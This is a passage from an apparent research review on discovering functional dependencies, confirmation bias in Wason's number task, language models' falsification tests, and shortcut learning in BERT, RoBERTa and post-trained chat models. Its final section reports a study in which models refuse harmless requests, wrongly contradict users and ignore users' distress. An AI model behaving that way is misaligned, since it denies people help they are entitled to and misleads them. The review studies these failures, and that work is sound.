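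Lin and colleagues tested LEIBNIZ on 601 relations whose functionality two experts agreed on. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a program ranks every functional relation above every non-functional one. LEIBNIZ reached 0.88 and AuContraire 0.61, while the earlier method that looked for number phrases reached 0.05. On ten phrases that are functional for one type of output but not for another, AuContraire was right half the time, the same as a program that gives both types the same label. LEIBNIZ was much better at distinguishing the two types.

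But cleaning the data can remove true counterexamples. If Freebase lists Harbour Bank but not Evening College, LEIBNIZ drops the tuple for Bruno's second job, and he appears to have one employer. Cleaning also can't recover facts that people don't write down. Lin and colleagues call a relation "textually functional" if it has several outputs in reality but usually only one in text. Their example is "collects", because people collect many things but writers usually mention a collection only when it makes the news.

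They later used LEIBNIZ to build a public list of 5,520 relations that are functional for particular types. The score they used for this list takes the amount of evidence into account. If f of n inputs look functional, the score is

G = 2[f ln(f/k) + (n − f) ln((n − f)/(n − k))], with k = n/4.

A relation scores about 28 if all 10 of its inputs look functional, and about 227 if 95 out of 100 do. The formula thus tolerates some noise and gives a low score to a short run without exceptions. It can't correct for textual functionality, though, because more web pages only add more people with one reported collection.

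An expert checked a random sample from the top 1,000 relations on the list. Of the sampled relations, 22% were badly formed or had types that made no sense, and about 80% of the rest were functional. So only about 62% of the sample was both well formed and functional. Textual functionality accounted for about half of the errors among the well-formed relations.

### When every input occurs once

The g3 error of Person→Employer is the smallest fraction of rows that must be deleted from a database table so that no person is listed with more than one employer. If the table has only one row per person, this error is zero, however many people have second jobs.

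The g3 error is also misleading when only a few inputs repeat. Keeping one row per input always makes the relation functional, so a table with N rows and K different inputs never requires more than N − K deletions. If a table lists the employers of 990 people in 1,000 rows, the error can't exceed 1%, even if everyone who appears twice has two different employers.

Giannella and Robertson proposed dividing the number of deletions by N − K instead of N. In the two tables of 110 rows, this gives 2/55 = 3.6% for year of birth and 1/1 = 100% for employers, so a tolerance of 5% now gives the right answer for both. But the 100% comes from a single repeated person, and would be the same if that person's second employer were a typing error. If no input repeats, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

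Mandros and colleagues start from a different measure, the fraction of information:

F = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the output column, which measures how uncertain its value is. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the input is known. F is 1 if the input determines the output and 0 if they are independent. In the original employer table, F is 1 because each person's name appears in only one row.

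One demonstration uses 1,000 random rows with independent columns, each with four possible values. The true F is always 0, but the estimate rises as more columns are added to the left side. Five columns have 1,024 possible combinations, so many combinations occur only once, and each of these seems to determine its output perfectly.

To correct for this, Mandros and colleagues average F over all possible shuffles of the outputs among the rows. This average estimates how high F would be by chance, and they subtract it from the original score to get the reliable fraction of information. In the employer table, every shuffle still gives each person one employer, so the average is 1 and the corrected score is 1 − 1 = 0.

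The corrected score is positive when repeated inputs agree more often than chance would predict. Suppose that one postcode has two rows with the city Alpha and another has two rows with the city Beta, so F = 1. Of the six ways to arrange these cities among the rows, two give F = 1 and four give F = 0, so the average is 1/3. The corrected score is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

A score of 0 means the table provides no evidence for a dependency, not that the dependency is false. A table with one row per person scores 0 for both year of birth and employer. The correction also doesn't detect selective recording. If everyone fills in the one-box form every month and always enters their main job, each person's rows agree far more often than they would by chance, and the score is well above 0 even though 100 people have second jobs. *Discovering Reliable Dependencies from Data* (2018) proves that finding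 the set of input columns with the highest corrected score is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can always do it quickly.

### How many dependencies are genuine?

To compare such measures, Parciak and colleagues needed tables whose genuine dependencies were known. In ten real tables, they considered dependencies between single columns that hold after deleting at most half the rows. Two people inspected 1,170 of these dependencies and judged 143 to be genuine. Of the 143, 126 held exactly and 17 did not because of errors in the data. All 143 had a g3 error below 1%.

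They then tested how well each measure picked out the 17 violated dependencies from 1,634 candidates. The main comparison used only 1,229 of these candidates because the two reliable measures were so slow to calculate.

| Measure | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| g3 | 0.67 |
| g3, divided by N − K | 0.90 |
| Fraction of information | 0.42 |
| Reliable fraction of information | 0.49 |
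| Reliable fraction of information, rescaled | 0.97 |
| μ⁺ | 0.95 |

Subtracting the chance level improved the fraction of information only slightly. Also dividing by 1 minus the chance level, which makes a perfect dependency score 1, improved it much more. In the postcode example, this division changes the score from 2/3 to 1. The measure μ⁺ makes a similar correction to the probability that two rows with the same input have the same output. Parciak and colleagues recommend μ⁺ because computing it for all 1,634 candidates took about two minutes, whereas the reliable scores took about 168 hours for 1,229.

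With only 17 targets, the small differences among the best three measures are weak evidence. They come from just two of the ten tables. The comparison also covers only dependencies that some rows violate, so it shows how well the measures recognise true dependencies despite noise, but not how well they reject accidental ones that hold in every row.

Missing values also cause problems. If two rows have no name, treating the blanks as the same person may create a false counterexample, while treating them as different people may hide a real one. Parciak and colleagues ignore any row with a blank in either column. Guo and Rekatsinas (2019) report in *Learning Functional Dependencies with Sparse Regression* that their method can recover true dependencies from noisy or incomplete data. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of earlier methods.

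### Newer tests for accidental dependencies

*Auto-Relate* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for dependencies that hold by accident. One example comes from a spreadsheet of airline ratings, where the "Downgrade" column is always 0 in the rows shown. An airline's bond rating therefore seems to determine whether it has been downgraded, but so does every other column.

Their perturbation test picks two rows at random, swaps their values in one or more of the relevant columns, and checks whether both rows still fit the original mapping from inputs to outputs. The swap should usually break a genuine relationship. For an exact dependency between two columns, the program swaps the inputs, the outputs or both, with equal probability. Swapping both only exchanges the rows, so the dependency always survives. Swapping one column preserves it only if the two rows have the same output. If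 a share q of pairs have the same output, the dependency survives (1 + 2q)/3 of the time.

For the "Downgrade" column q is 1, so the dependency always survives and the test rejects it. But the survival rate doesn't depend on how often inputs repeat. If four people each have one row and a different employer, q is 0 and the survival rate is 1/3, the lowest possible. Used alone, the test would give this untested dependency the highest possible rating. Mandros and colleagues' correction gives it 0 because each shuffled table can define a new mapping, whereas Han and colleagues keep the original mapping.

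For noisy data, Han and colleagues also test whether violations are related to other columns. If most people with two employers have "evening" in a shift column, the violations are probably not typing errors, and the program rejects the dependency because it seems to omit a relevant column. On a benchmark drawn from 58,679 spreadsheets and database tables, their full method had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87, 59% higher than the best of 18 alternatives. This average also covers arithmetic formulas and text transformations, so it doesn't measure accuracy on functional dependencies alone.

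Even when a dependency is true, the table may not show which rows are wrong. In an example from Wan and Han's *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026), four rows place a postcode in Gamma and two place the same postcode in Delta. A program that follows the majority would flag the two Delta rows as errors, but the four Gamma rows could instead repeat one mistake. If the postcode covers both cities, all six rows could be correct and the dependency false.

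Wan and Han calculate how many errors a table could contain before flagging minority values might do more harm than good. They examined 21,981 dependencies in five data sets. Many pairs of dependencies with almost the same g3 error and share of flagged values differed at least tenfold in how many errors they could tolerate beyond the minimum needed to explain the data. Their calculation assumes that the dependency holds in the correct data, apart from a limited number of exceptions, so it can't show that a relation is functional.

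They also added errors to clean data to see when flagging would fail. For 15 of the 17 dependencies tested, the guarantee held whenever the errors were random. With the same number of errors, flagging always failed when one wrong value filled 70% of the rows for each affected input. Mistakes can repeat this way when one website copies another, and a program that counts each copy separately will treat the copies as agreement.

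### Asking a language model

Some recent systems use a language model to assess which dependencies make sense. If no row in a table contradicts Person→Employer, no score calculated from the table alone can show that it is false. A model that has learned from its training text that people can have second jobs can still reject it.

*Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model* (2026) describes REMIX, a system that generates artificial databases resembling real ones. REMIX gives a language model the table structure, summaries of the data and example rows, and asks it to propose dependencies. REMIX's designers warn that the proposals can be incomplete and inaccurate, so the system checks them against the data, allowing a small share of violations. This can remove a proposal that many rows contradict. But if the model wrongly proposes that each person has one employer,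 and the table has only one row per person, the proposal will pass because no rows can contradict it.

*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) also combines a model's judgement with evidence from the full table. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer meaningful relationships, such as a code that determines a name. For a large dependency that holds exactly, the model can leave the mapping blank, and the program fills in the most common output for each input in the data. If the model accepted Person→Employer from the original four rows, the mapping would list only Harbour Bank for Bruno, and a synthetic row with his evening job would count as a violation.

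## Do people and language models look for counterexamples?

A program that receives a finished table can't look for a counterexample such as Bruno's second job, but a person or a language model that can ask questions could. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) tested whether 29 psychology undergraduates would look for counterexamples without being told to.

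### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers and a reason for choosing each set. After each set, Wason said whether it fit. He asked the student to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he said so and the student carried on. The session ended when the student found the right rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

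The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Many students thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two". They tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, were told each time that the numbers fit, and announced the narrower rule. Only six students were right at their first announcement, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Nine of the 22 then announced at least one more wrong rule.

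One of the six who succeeded wrote 8, 10, 12 as her second set, to test even numbers that increase by two. She then tried 2, 6, 10, which has larger steps, and later 1, 17, 23, which has only odd numbers. Both sets fit the rule. A less successful student announced four wrong rules in turn: one adds two each time, the middle number is the average of the other two, neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and one always adds the same number. She found the correct rule only after trying 1, 4, 9, her first set with unequal steps.

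To measure this difference, Wason compared each reason a student gave with the accompanying set of numbers and all the sets that followed. He then divided the number of incompatible sets by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right the first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 wrote no incompatible sets before announcing their rule. The six also wrote more sets, an average of 8 compared with 3.7, so they may have been more patient as well as better at choosing tests.

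The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both the true rule and the guess "numbers that increase by two", so learning that it doesn't fit the rule is no evidence against the guess. The set 1, 4, 9 refutes the guess because it fits the true rule but not the guess. Bruno's evening job refutes functionality in the same way, because it is a true example that the learner's claim excludes.

Wason's students started with a narrow guess, as the subset principle recommends, but some made the mistake of testing only sets that fit it. In Gold's model, a narrow guess is safe because every true example eventually arrives. Wason's students had to choose their own examples, so those who tried only fitting sets never saw the examples that would have corrected their guess.

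Nine students in Wason's experiment announced a second wrong rule, though by then they knew that another rule could fit. Wason considered whether the students were used to number puzzles with a single right answer and so didn't expect other rules to fit, but this can't explain the second wrong rules. In more than half of all cases, the first set of numbers a student wrote after hearing that a rule was wrong still fit that rule.

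### When an expected "yes" can turn out to be "no"

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the term conflates testing cases that are expected to have the property in question with avoiding refutation. People tend to do the first, which Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy. A positive test can still refute a guess, unless every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule. For example, if the guess is "numbers that increase by two" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", the answer to every positive test is "yes".

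| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess refute it? | Can a set that doesn't fit the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes, for example 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | Yes, for example 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | No |

If the guess and the true rule have no members in common, every positive test refutes the guess. That can't happen in Wason's task, since 2, 4, 6 fits both. Wason chose a rule broader than the guesses that 2, 4, 6 suggests, which is the only case where positive tests can't refute a wrong guess. If he had chosen "consecutive even numbers", a student with a broader guess could never have refuted it by testing only sets outside the guess.

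Klayman and Ha also argue that positive testing is often a good strategy under realistic conditions. In one of their examples, an astronomer has a rule for predicting which stars have planets. Of 1,000 stars, 10 have planets. The rule picks out 10 stars, but only five of them have planets. Checking one of the 10 chosen stars has a 50% chance of refuting the rule. Checking one of the other 990 has only about a 0.5% chance, because just five of them have planets.

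People solved Wason's task much more often in a version by Tweney and colleagues (1980) than in the original. The experimenters labelled every set of numbers either DAX or MED, instead of saying whether it fit the rule. DAX meant "increasing", and MED covered everything else. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they now had two guesses, one for each label, and tested each with examples they expected to fit. A positive test of the guess about MED can refute the guess about DAX.

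### Functionality as a guess that is too narrow

Like Wason's students, a learner who wrongly believes that "works for" is functional makes a guess that is narrower than the truth. The learner expects each person to have only the employer listed in the table. If some people have two employers, the pairs the learner expects are only some of the true ones.

Suppose a learner guesses that each person has only one employer. If the learner asks where a new person works and accepts one answer, any employer named will fit the guess. Even a thousand such questions can't refute it, because they produce the same table as the one-box form. But if the learner asks whether Bruno works anywhere else, expecting "no", a "yes" refutes the guess.

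A "no" from Bruno settles the matter only for him, so the learner still has to ask other people. The wording also matters. If a town has 500 employers, asking Bruno about one other employer at random has a 1 in 499 chance of naming the college, while "anywhere else" covers all 499 at once. Wason's students had no such general question, because each test covered only one set of numbers. (Query learning, the formal study of such questions, also counts how many a learner needs.)

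### One name per object

Young children often act as if naming were functional, with only one name for each object. Developmental psychologists call this tendency mutual exclusivity. Markman and Wachtel (1988), in *Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words*, showed three-year-olds a familiar object whose name they knew and an unfamiliar one. When the experimenter asked for an object by a made-up name, the children usually chose the unfamiliar one.

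This default helps children learn words for the same reason that functionality helped FFOIL. If a child knows that an object is a cup, the default rules out every other name for it, so nobody has to tell the child that the cup is not a whisk. The default is false even within one language, since a dog can also be called an animal or a pet. The experiment also doesn't prove that children believe each object has only one name. They may instead reason that an adult who wanted the cup would have said "cup".

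Children who grow up with two languages regularly hear two names for one object. Byers-Heinlein and Werker (2009), in *Monolingual, Bilingual, Trilingual*, tracked where infants of 17 and 18 months looked when they heard a new word. Monolingual infants looked more at the unfamiliar object, bilingual infants did so only marginally, and trilingual infants did not. This fits the idea that hearing second names weakens the default assumption of one name per object, although the groups may also differ in other ways. A bilingual child could also keep a narrower assumption of one name per object in each language, just as (Person, Year)→Employer can hold when Person→Employer does not.

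### Language models and number rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a version of Wason's task with 16 rules. Each starting set of numbers fit four of them. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each set was used in four games, one for each rule it fit, for a total of 80 games per model. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a set of numbers and learned whether that set fit the hidden rule. The model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. Unlike Wason's students, the models could learn that a guess was wrong only through their own tests.

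To measure positive testing, Jhaveri and colleagues had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next set fit the guess. A person reviewed 200 of these classifications and agreed with 197. Jhaveri and colleagues then divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. Wason's ratio differs slightly because he also counted sets that conflicted with ideas a student had already given up, so his figure of 1.79 is not a target for the models.

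Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the previous example, reverse it, and test whether the numbers still fit. In "Dual goal", they used the labels DAX and MED and asked for a rule for each. The table gives the success rate, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests in brackets.

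| Model | Standard prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
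| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model mostly tested numbers that fit its guess. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess and before running any tests, so its tests never led it to a correct rule.

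The two prompts clearly helped the models that reason before answering. The abstract gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the six rows with reasoning. Across all 11 rows, the average rises from about 32% to 39%. Without reasoning, the thinking-in-opposites prompt raised success by an average of 6 percentage points, and the dual-goal prompt lowered it by the same amount.

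Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without the special prompt. They recorded the tests that a model proposed when prompted to think in opposites, then trained a model to produce the same tests under the standard prompt. Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests. Qwen3-8B reached 59% after training on the larger model's tests and 35% after training on its own, though the latter improvement narrowly missed statistical significance.

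Some of this improvement carried over to another task, in which the model places objects on a device and must work out which ones switch it on. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, up from 57% before training, but the 8B model trained on its own tests barely improved. In the same task, the prompt to think in opposites raised the untrained Qwen3-32B's success rate to 86%, but added only two percentage points each for QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model.

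The trained 8B model also did better on competition mathematics when it could retry up to five times, solving 60% of one set of problems against 33% for the untrained model. But the experimenters told the model each time that its answer was wrong, so the result is about how the model responds to being refuted and doesn't show that it would look for counterexamples itself.

### Language models and categories

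In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), the hidden rule is a category such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower category inside it. A player who sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *Tarsius glis* may guess "vertebrates". Any other vertebrates it proposes will also fit the rule, because all vertebrates are animals. To discover that the rule is broader, it has to propose animals that aren't vertebrates, such as three insects.

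Twelve models played 100 games each: GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-24B, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5. On each of its 20 turns, a player could test three items or guess the rule, and it learned whether each guess was right. A separate copy of the same model, the oracle, judged the tests and guesses. Developers had released stronger models by October 2026, which neither these results nor those on number rules cover.

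GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 41% and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. For each game, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated the share of positive tests, in which the player expected the items to fit its own guess. This share averaged 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 82% for Llama-4-Maverick. Models with a higher share generally found the rule in fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models.

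A regression on all 1,200 games gave a similar result after allowing for differences between models. Its coefficients imply that a typical model would win about 88% of games if it ran no positive tests and about 10% if it ran only positive tests. The same pattern appeared within individual models. For example, positive tests made up about 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost.

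A player could also fail because the oracle gave a wrong answer. A person checked one test judgement and one guess judgement per game, and most models were right 85% to 95% of the time as oracles. In the regression, an error in either judgement made no clear difference to success. MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano had broadly similar accuracy as oracles but won 35%, 58% and 12% of their games, respectively.

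However, two checks per game miss many errors. If an oracle makes ten independent judgements in a game and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, 65% of games contain at least one error, but two checks find an error in only 19% of games. Many games that the regression treated as error-free may therefore have contained errors, which would make the effect of errors look smaller than it is. The oracle also labelled tests as positive or not, and the human checks did not cover those labels.

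Failure was associated with the kinds of guesses players made, as well as with positive testing. Bertolazzi and colleagues used GPT-5-Mini to compare each guess with the hidden rule. In lost games, more of the guesses only partly overlapped with the rule, and a positive test can refute such a guess. Some players also switched to guesses about properties of the words, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost.

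### Does positive testing cause failure?

If a guess is narrower than the truth, positive tests can never refute it, so a learner who runs only positive tests would need some other reason to abandon it. This extreme case follows from logic and needs no experiment. The experiments study learners who mix positive and negative tests, and the causal evidence for those learners is weaker.

The *FalsifyBench* results are correlations, since the players chose their own tests. Comparing a model's won and lost games controls for differences between models but not between games. When the hidden category was "artifact", models ran the most positive tests and won the fewest games. Artifacts are so varied that a player may struggle to think of both a broader guess and items outside its current guess. Hard games could therefore cause both positive testing and failure.

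The prompts in *Failing to Falsify* are better evidence, because the same models played the same games with and without them. The prompts increased success for models with reasoning, but they changed more than the share of positive tests. The prompt to think in opposites also directs the model to vary one feature at a time, which helps it identify the features that matter. With this prompt, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

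In other comparisons, too, success rose without a clear rise in the ratio. The three Qwen3 models solved more games when they reasoned before answering, even though a larger share of their tests were positive. Training Qwen3-8B on the larger model's tests under the standard prompt raised its success from 21% to 44%, while its ratio rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, and that change in the ratio could be due to chance.

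In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues listed 12 possible rules in the prompt and told the models that all were equally likely. This ruled out failures caused by never thinking of the right rule. Thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B (from 0.87 to 1.91) and Qwen3-32B (from 1.00 to 2.05), but Qwen3-14B's success rate stayed at 79% and Qwen3-32B's rose only from 77% to 79%. Qwen3-8B improved more, from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task had become too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. Another possibility is that part of the benefit in the original games came from thinking of new rules, which the list made unnecessary.

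## Do neural networks make the same mistake outside their training distribution?

The language models in those games chose their own tests, but a neural network usually can't do that during training. Its developers supply labelled examples, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. If two features always occur together in the examples, the labels can't show which one matters.

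### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a network learns to label pictures 1 or 0 from a training set that contains only red squares labelled 1 and blue circles labelled 0.

| Picture | Colour | Shape | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Square | 1 |
| 2 | Red | Square | 1 |
| 3 | Blue | Circle | 0 |
| 4 | Blue | Circle | 0 |

Colour→Label and Shape→Label both hold. No pair of rows in the original employer table tested Person→Employer, but here pictures 1 and 2 have the same colour and the same label, so they test Colour→Label and are consistent with it. With 1,000 red squares and 1,000 blue circles, 999,000 pairs would be consistent with it in the same way, and a measure such as μ⁺ would give the dependency a perfect score. But any two pictures with the same colour also have the same shape, so no pair tests colour separately from shape.

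A fifth picture, a red circle labelled 0, would form a counterexample to Colour→Label with any of the red squares, which are labelled 1. Shape→Label would still hold. If the red circle were labelled 1, it would refute Shape→Label instead. Without a label, it would refute only Colour→Shape and Shape→Colour. Both of these held in the first four pictures, so colour predicted the label as well as shape did.

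A shortcut feature s always agrees with the label y in the training data, so the dependency s→y holds there but fails elsewhere. Colour is a shortcut feature if it always matches the label in training but the correct label depends on shape. Similarly, FOIL's rule for reversing lists was right for every list in its vocabulary but wrong for longer ones. Shortcut features can also become columns in a table. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes patterns in training texts and writes each one as a short test that is true or false of any text, so each test can be a column.

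### Where the comparison breaks down

The network's mistake is to rely on a feature that determines the label only in the training data. It doesn't wrongly conclude that the label is a function of the picture, since that is true in this example and a standard classifier gives one answer per picture by design. Flach's program reports the dependencies it finds, whereas the network only outputs labels, so observers have to infer from its answers to pictures such as red circles whether it relies on colour, shape or some mixture of the two.

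One counterexample permanently refutes a dependency, but training on it may hardly change a network. Training reduces the average error, and a network that relies on colour already has a very low average error if it gets only one red circle wrong among 2,000 pictures. It could also memorise that picture and still rely on colour for the others.

Flach's program would list both Colour→Label and Shape→Label, whereas a network has to give some answer for a red circle. Its answer depends on its design and training procedure as well as the data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies this for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, in a simplified setting where the correct label depends on two features in combination. As the title indicates, the procedure prioritizes a simpler shortcut. In other settings, a network may tend to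 use the intended feature, so ambiguous training data don't always lead to failure.

### Word overlap in place of inference

A well-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could classify this pair correctly by outputting "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It would then also wrongly output "yes" if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

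McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this shortcut in networks trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. In 2,158 of these pairs, the first sentence contains all the words of the second and implies it. In another 261, it contains all the words but does not imply the second. The dependency from word overlap to "yes" therefore already fails in the training data, with a g3 error of about 11% among the overlapping pairs, whereas Flach's program would have dropped the dependency at the first contradiction.

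But these 261 pairs are only 0.07% of the training set, and in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could learn to treat negation as an exception and otherwise keep relying on overlap. This resembles how Flach's program can repair a failed dependency by adding a column to its left side.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out what the networks had learned. It contains 30,000 overlapping pairs, and in half of them the first sentence does not imply the second. They tested four networks, including BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. The last column gives its accuracy after training on additional pairs similar to those in HANS.

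| How the second sentence overlaps with the first | Implied | Not implied | Not implied, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, possibly in another order | 95% | 16% | 100% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| A complete clause | 98% | 16% | 100% |

The other three networks also failed on almost all the pairs without an implication. The sentences were hard for people too, but people don't seem to have relied on overlap, since online participants were right on 75% of the pairs with an implication and 77% of those without one.

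BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier tests had found that it did well on grammatical tasks that require this distinction. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI had not made clear how the distinction bears on inference. The network's design also matters, because one that received the grammatical structure of each sentence did slightly better than two others trained on the same pairs.

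### What the added counterexamples taught BERT

The extra training set had 30,000 new pairs, built on the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS. Of these, 15,000 were counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, whereas the original training data had 261. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs did not fall (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). But BERT could have achieved its perfect scores by memorising which patterns go with which answer.

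McCoy and colleagues therefore left some patterns out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. It often did well. In one omitted pattern, a sentence such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" doesn't imply "The senator saw the actor". BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from 1% to 93% after the extra training. On sentences that begin with words such as "probably", it rose from 8% to 84%.

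In one experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences only where the answer was "yes", and BERT then got every passive with the answer "no" wrong. In another, they included passives only where the answer was "no", and BERT got every passive with the answer "yes" wrong, though it had been right on all of them before the extra training. Each set of added pairs contained a new accidental dependency, from passive sentences to a single answer, which BERT seems to have learned.

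Another test used comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, which appear in neither HANS nor the added pairs. BERT's accuracy when the answer was "no" rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### How much pretraining changes the choice

BERT's developers pretrained it on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples for a particular task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa, a similar language model, to examine how the amount of pretraining affects the choice between two features that fit the labelled examples equally well.

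In one of their 20 tasks, every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 has neither property. Each test sentence has exactly one of the two properties, so the network's answers show which one it uses. The other tasks also pair a grammatical feature with a superficial one, such as capital letters or sentence length.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples that fit the grammatical rule but contradict the superficial one. Networks began to favour the grammatical rule at different points in different tasks.

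| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (the public RoBERTa-base) | About 0% |

Ten counterexamples refute the superficial rule as conclusively as 100 do, but ten often had too little effect on the networks with less pretraining. Most of those networks could detect the grammatical features, since they learned them easily from unambiguous training sentences. But they needed much more pretraining text before they relied on these features when a superficial one was also available.

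In some of these tasks, networks trained only on confirming examples did not usually take the shortcut. RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical rule in the tasks involving "the", even though "the" predicted every training label. Most of the networks also ignored sentence length. But in other tasks, especially those involving capital letters, RoBERTa-base followed the superficial rule much of the time.

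Even the smallest proportion of counterexamples in this experiment is larger than the proportion in MNLI's training set, where 261 pairs contradict the overlap shortcut.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that much larger models still take shortcuts, although this trend suggests that more pretraining could eventually make networks choose the intended feature reliably. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a correction.

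Murray and colleagues attribute such behaviour to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers combine many sets of examples, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. The examples show when a behaviour should occur but rarely when it should not, so this is a form of positive-only learning. If all the examples that teach a model to write code are also unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal language with code.

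They built a program that searches for prompts that make a model respond in the wrong way. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts from each search actually made the model fail.

| Model | Needless code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
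| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These figures show that failures exist and are easy to find, but not how often users encounter them, because the program looks for failures. When Murray and colleagues rephrased each of the worst prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to every version, the models typically still failed tens of percent of the time. A search for needless mathematics found far lower failure rates, between 0% and 24%.

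The results don't show a simple effect of size. Opus, the largest of the three Claude models, did much better than Haiku, the smallest, on refusals and contradictions, but it ignored users' needs more often. The three models may also differ in their post-training data, so we can't attribute these differences to size alone.

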